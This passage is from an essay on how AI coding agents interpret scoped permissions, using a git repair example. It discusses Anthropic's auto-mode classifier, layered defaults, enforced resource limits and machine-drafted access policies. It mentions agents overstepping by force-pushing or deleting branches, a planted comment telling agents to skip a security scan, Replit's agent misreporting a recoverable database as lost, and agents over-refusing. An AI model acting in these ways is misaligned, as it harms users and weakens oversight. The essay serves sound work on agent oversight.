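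An agent that reads its permissions narrowly can also skip a step and say so. Auto mode usually blocks an action instead of asking about it, and about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work, though the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. The objection does rule out a default of asking about every gap in the instruction.

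### Why a reasonable reading is hard to audit

Oversight often involves someone who wasn't part of the conversation, such as a colleague investigating a missing branch. That person can check whether the agent followed a minimal reading with little more than the instruction, the task and the commands the agent ran. Checking a reasonable reading also requires knowing what the team normally does and what the agent had noticed.

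Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules because judgement adapts to situations nobody foresaw, but they accept that it is somewhat less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. They favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. A force-push over `main` meets at least the first of these conditions, unlike a commit to `login-fix`, which meets none.

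The principal may still find the reasonable reading easier to predict, because it is based on what they meant. Our developer expected a push without having a rule about pushes in mind. So the person who granted the permission may be able to predict a reading that no one else can.

In Anthropic's experiments, a version of its classifier that saw only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' output to the user's words made the classifier worse at catching overreach, which Anthropic suspects is because a shorter record is easier to read. Such a reviewer can more easily check an interpretation based on the principal's words than one based on a habit the agent found in the project's history.

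A colleague who misunderstands "clean up" makes one mistake, whereas Askell and colleagues note that a model's errors can repeat across many conversations. But users can learn a widely used model's habits, and its developer can correct a bad habit for everybody at once.

### Narrow permissions and broad restrictions

A popular compromise is to read permissions narrowly and restrictions broadly. Claude's constitution contains a version of this rule, under which Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about those that make it more conservative. Suppose the company running an app allows Claude to curse, but the user's message includes text, supposedly from the company, telling it not to. Claude can simply comply, because it would have followed the same request from the user.

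That example concerns who wrote an instruction, but the same idea applies to scope. An agent that reads a ban too broadly usually leaves out something useful, while one that reads a permission too broadly does something unwanted. Auto mode goes further for some actions. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

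If agents applied the rule rigidly, people would find it hard to change their minds. OpenAI's 2025 text let a later instruction replace a conflicting earlier one at the same level of authority. A developer who first bans pushes and later asks for one surely wants the agent to follow the later request. An agent that kept enforcing the ban would be harder to control, even if it looked cautious.

The rule can also block the approved way of doing something. Many teams ban direct pushes to `main` because they want changes to go through pull requests. If an agent reads "never push to `main`" as a ban on getting anything into `main`, it will refuse to open the pull request the team wants.

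More serious failures can occur when reading a restriction broadly gives the agent more freedom to act. The more broadly an agent reads "Don't leave any old branches on the remote", the more it deletes. A broad reading of "Don't bother me until it's finished" would have the agent keep working without raising even a serious doubt.

A better version of the rule would be based on effects instead of wording. When in doubt, the agent should choose the reading under which it changes less and the principal learns more. An agent told "Don't bother me" would then skip trivial questions, but it would also hold off on any doubtful deletion and raise it in its final report.

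This version also helps with restrictions from people without authority. A comment planted in a file might tell agents not to run the security scan or not to mention a change to the user. Following it would weaken oversight. Askell and colleagues allow less suspicion only toward content that would make Claude safer, more ethical or more cautious.

### A default in layers

The arguments so far support different readings for different actions. We can combine them as follows:

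1. Act if the principal named the action or the task needs it, and it is easy to reverse and affects nobody else.
2. Ask if the task plausibly includes an action that is hard to reverse or affects others, unless the principal has already named both the action and its object.
3. Leave other actions alone.
4. Report every interpretation made and every step left undone.

In a 2025 text, OpenAI told the model to ask before potentially costly actions when it had reason to doubt an instruction. OpenAI also called for a written record of the agreed scope, listing the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. Every scope was to include a timer, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Any subagents had to obey the same limits and any order to stop. Before an irreversible step, the model was to consider making a backup or doing a trial run, and to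 record how someone could reverse or limit the damage.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests written policies for common situations and human approval for rare or sensitive ones. In one version, a person must approve the use of any resource that the policy neither allows nor forbids. Anthropic's block rules for auto mode target similar dangers, including irreversible loss, skipped reviews and changes to shared resources.

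In the git example, the layered default permits the commit. It does not permit the actions in rows 5, 6, 8 and 10, because the developer gave no sign of wanting them. Like the reasonable reading, it rules out skipping the hook and using the release token. If the team's habits are unclear, the agent can ask whether to merge the repair and push `main`.

The first layer, applied strictly, excludes the push of `login-fix` in row 2, just as the minimal reading does. It seems better to let the first layer include steps the team usually takes, provided the agent can point to evidence such as a written guideline. This makes the default a little less predictable, but only for actions the developer can easily see and correct.

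The agent might then report: "I took 'the git tasks' to mean the login repair. I committed it and pushed its branch. I didn't merge it, because your team reviews changes first." A report listing 60 such decisions would go unread, so the agent should put the least expected ones at the top. The harness should also keep its own record of the commands, because an agent's account can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that a database was lost when it could be recovered.

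The default relies on the agent knowing which actions are reversible and whom they affect, and current agents often misjudge both. Software can look up some of these facts. For example, auto mode's classifier now checks before a push whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since a push that is routine for one destination can leak information at another.

An agent might also make many small changes, such as a reversible change to each of 40 branches. The developer could then need a morning to undo them all. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on aggregation as one of the main gaps in current systems for authorising agents. A limit on the number of changes per task would help, although the right number depends on the task.

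The boundaries between the layers can change. Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation" as a heuristic, under which people widen an agent's scope only where they have evidence of, among other things, bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and effective human control. A team that has practised restoring deleted branches could reasonably let an agent delete merged ones without asking, but a team without backups shouldn't.

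The layered default seems to serve oversight best of those considered here, because it confines most of the agent's guesses to actions that the principal can see and undo. The case for it still rests mainly on reasoning, since none of the studies described here compares it with the four readings on the same tasks.

### The case for explicit, enforced limits

Some researchers would say this asks too much of any reading. If an agent's interpretation is the only thing protecting a company's main branch, the company has set up its systems badly. On this view, ordinary software should enforce explicit limits on the agent's authority, whatever the agent believes about its instructions.

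South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a read-only folder. They favor relying mainly on resource limits, because software can list resources and check access to them without interpreting anything. Natural language can guide the agent, but they consider it too imprecise to be the only safeguard. Even if an attacker tricks the agent or the agent's goals are wrong, it can't use a resource that the system blocks. In their design, the user signs a digital token that names the agent, states its limits and can expire. The services the agent contacts can verify that token.

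Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise want least privilege built into the system instead of left to a model's behaviour. They treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", that the system checks whenever the agent acts. Each time the agent delegates part of the work, the scope must narrow. They consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, so they limit which resources it can reach. For example, a company might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

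Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should decide whether to allow an action when the agent calls a tool. It should check that the right person authorised this particular action, for this task and in the current context, rather than rely on a valid credential alone.

Enforced limits can also block an action the user really wants, which even a perfect reading of the user can't do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) distinguishes permissions from intent alignment, which aims to make an agent follow its user's goals and values, and notes that permissions must sometimes counteract that aim. A developer in a hurry may sincerely want to force-push over `main`. An agent that understood this perfectly would do it, so the team needs a limit that applies to both the developer and the agent.

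Suppose the team spends a few minutes setting its server to accept changes from the agent's account only on `login-fix`, and moving the release token to another machine. The agent then can't push to `main`, delete the colleagues' branches or use the token, so the team is safe from the outcomes in rows 4, 8, 10 and 12 however the agent reads its permissions.

The same limits do not protect the developer's unfinished local branch. The agent needs write access to the local repository to commit the repair, and that access also lets it delete branches there. The limits also do not distinguish an ordinary push of `login-fix` from a force-push to it. The team could add rules for these cases, but South and colleagues acknowledge that such policies can become long, suit open-ended tasks poorly and need updating for each environment. Even the rule "give it the smallest permission" may have more than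 one answer. The agent still has to interpret its instructions within whatever limits the team sets.

People may also avoid the decisions that explicit limits require. Yan's participants mostly did this by choosing "ask". Yan calls this a "commitment-design" problem and recommends that permission screens show clearly what a rule decides now and what it leaves for later.

### Checking a limit that a machine wrote

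Few people want to write access rules by hand, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft them. In their example, a user lets an agent read and edit directories about "projectAlpha" but not financial folders. The model turns this instruction into a formal policy that lists the project's resources and denies access to "financials2023". The user then reviews the policy and corrects any errors.

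The example also shows how such a policy can go wrong. If the project contains another financial folder called `invoices`, or gains one for 2024, a ban on "financials2023" doesn't cover it. The user presumably meant those folders too, but the rule looks correct to anyone who doesn't think of them. South and colleagues recognise that reviewers can miss subtle translation errors and that long policies are harder to compare with the original sentence. A policy that was right at first can become wrong as the project changes, and an attacker may be able to trick the model into drafting one that allows too much.

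Formal proofs don't solve this. Ibrahim and Li prove that their system can add rules for agents while preserving an organisation's existing ones. Such a proof takes the written rules as given, so it can succeed even if someone has listed the wrong folders.

A more promising check is to show the user specific actions the policy would allow or block, such as opening `invoices`, and ask whether each result is right. But the software has to choose revealing examples without knowing what the user meant, and users may answer differently when a real request arrives. A model asked to turn "handle the git tasks" into a policy would also have to choose between the same readings as the agent, but earlier and with less information about the work.
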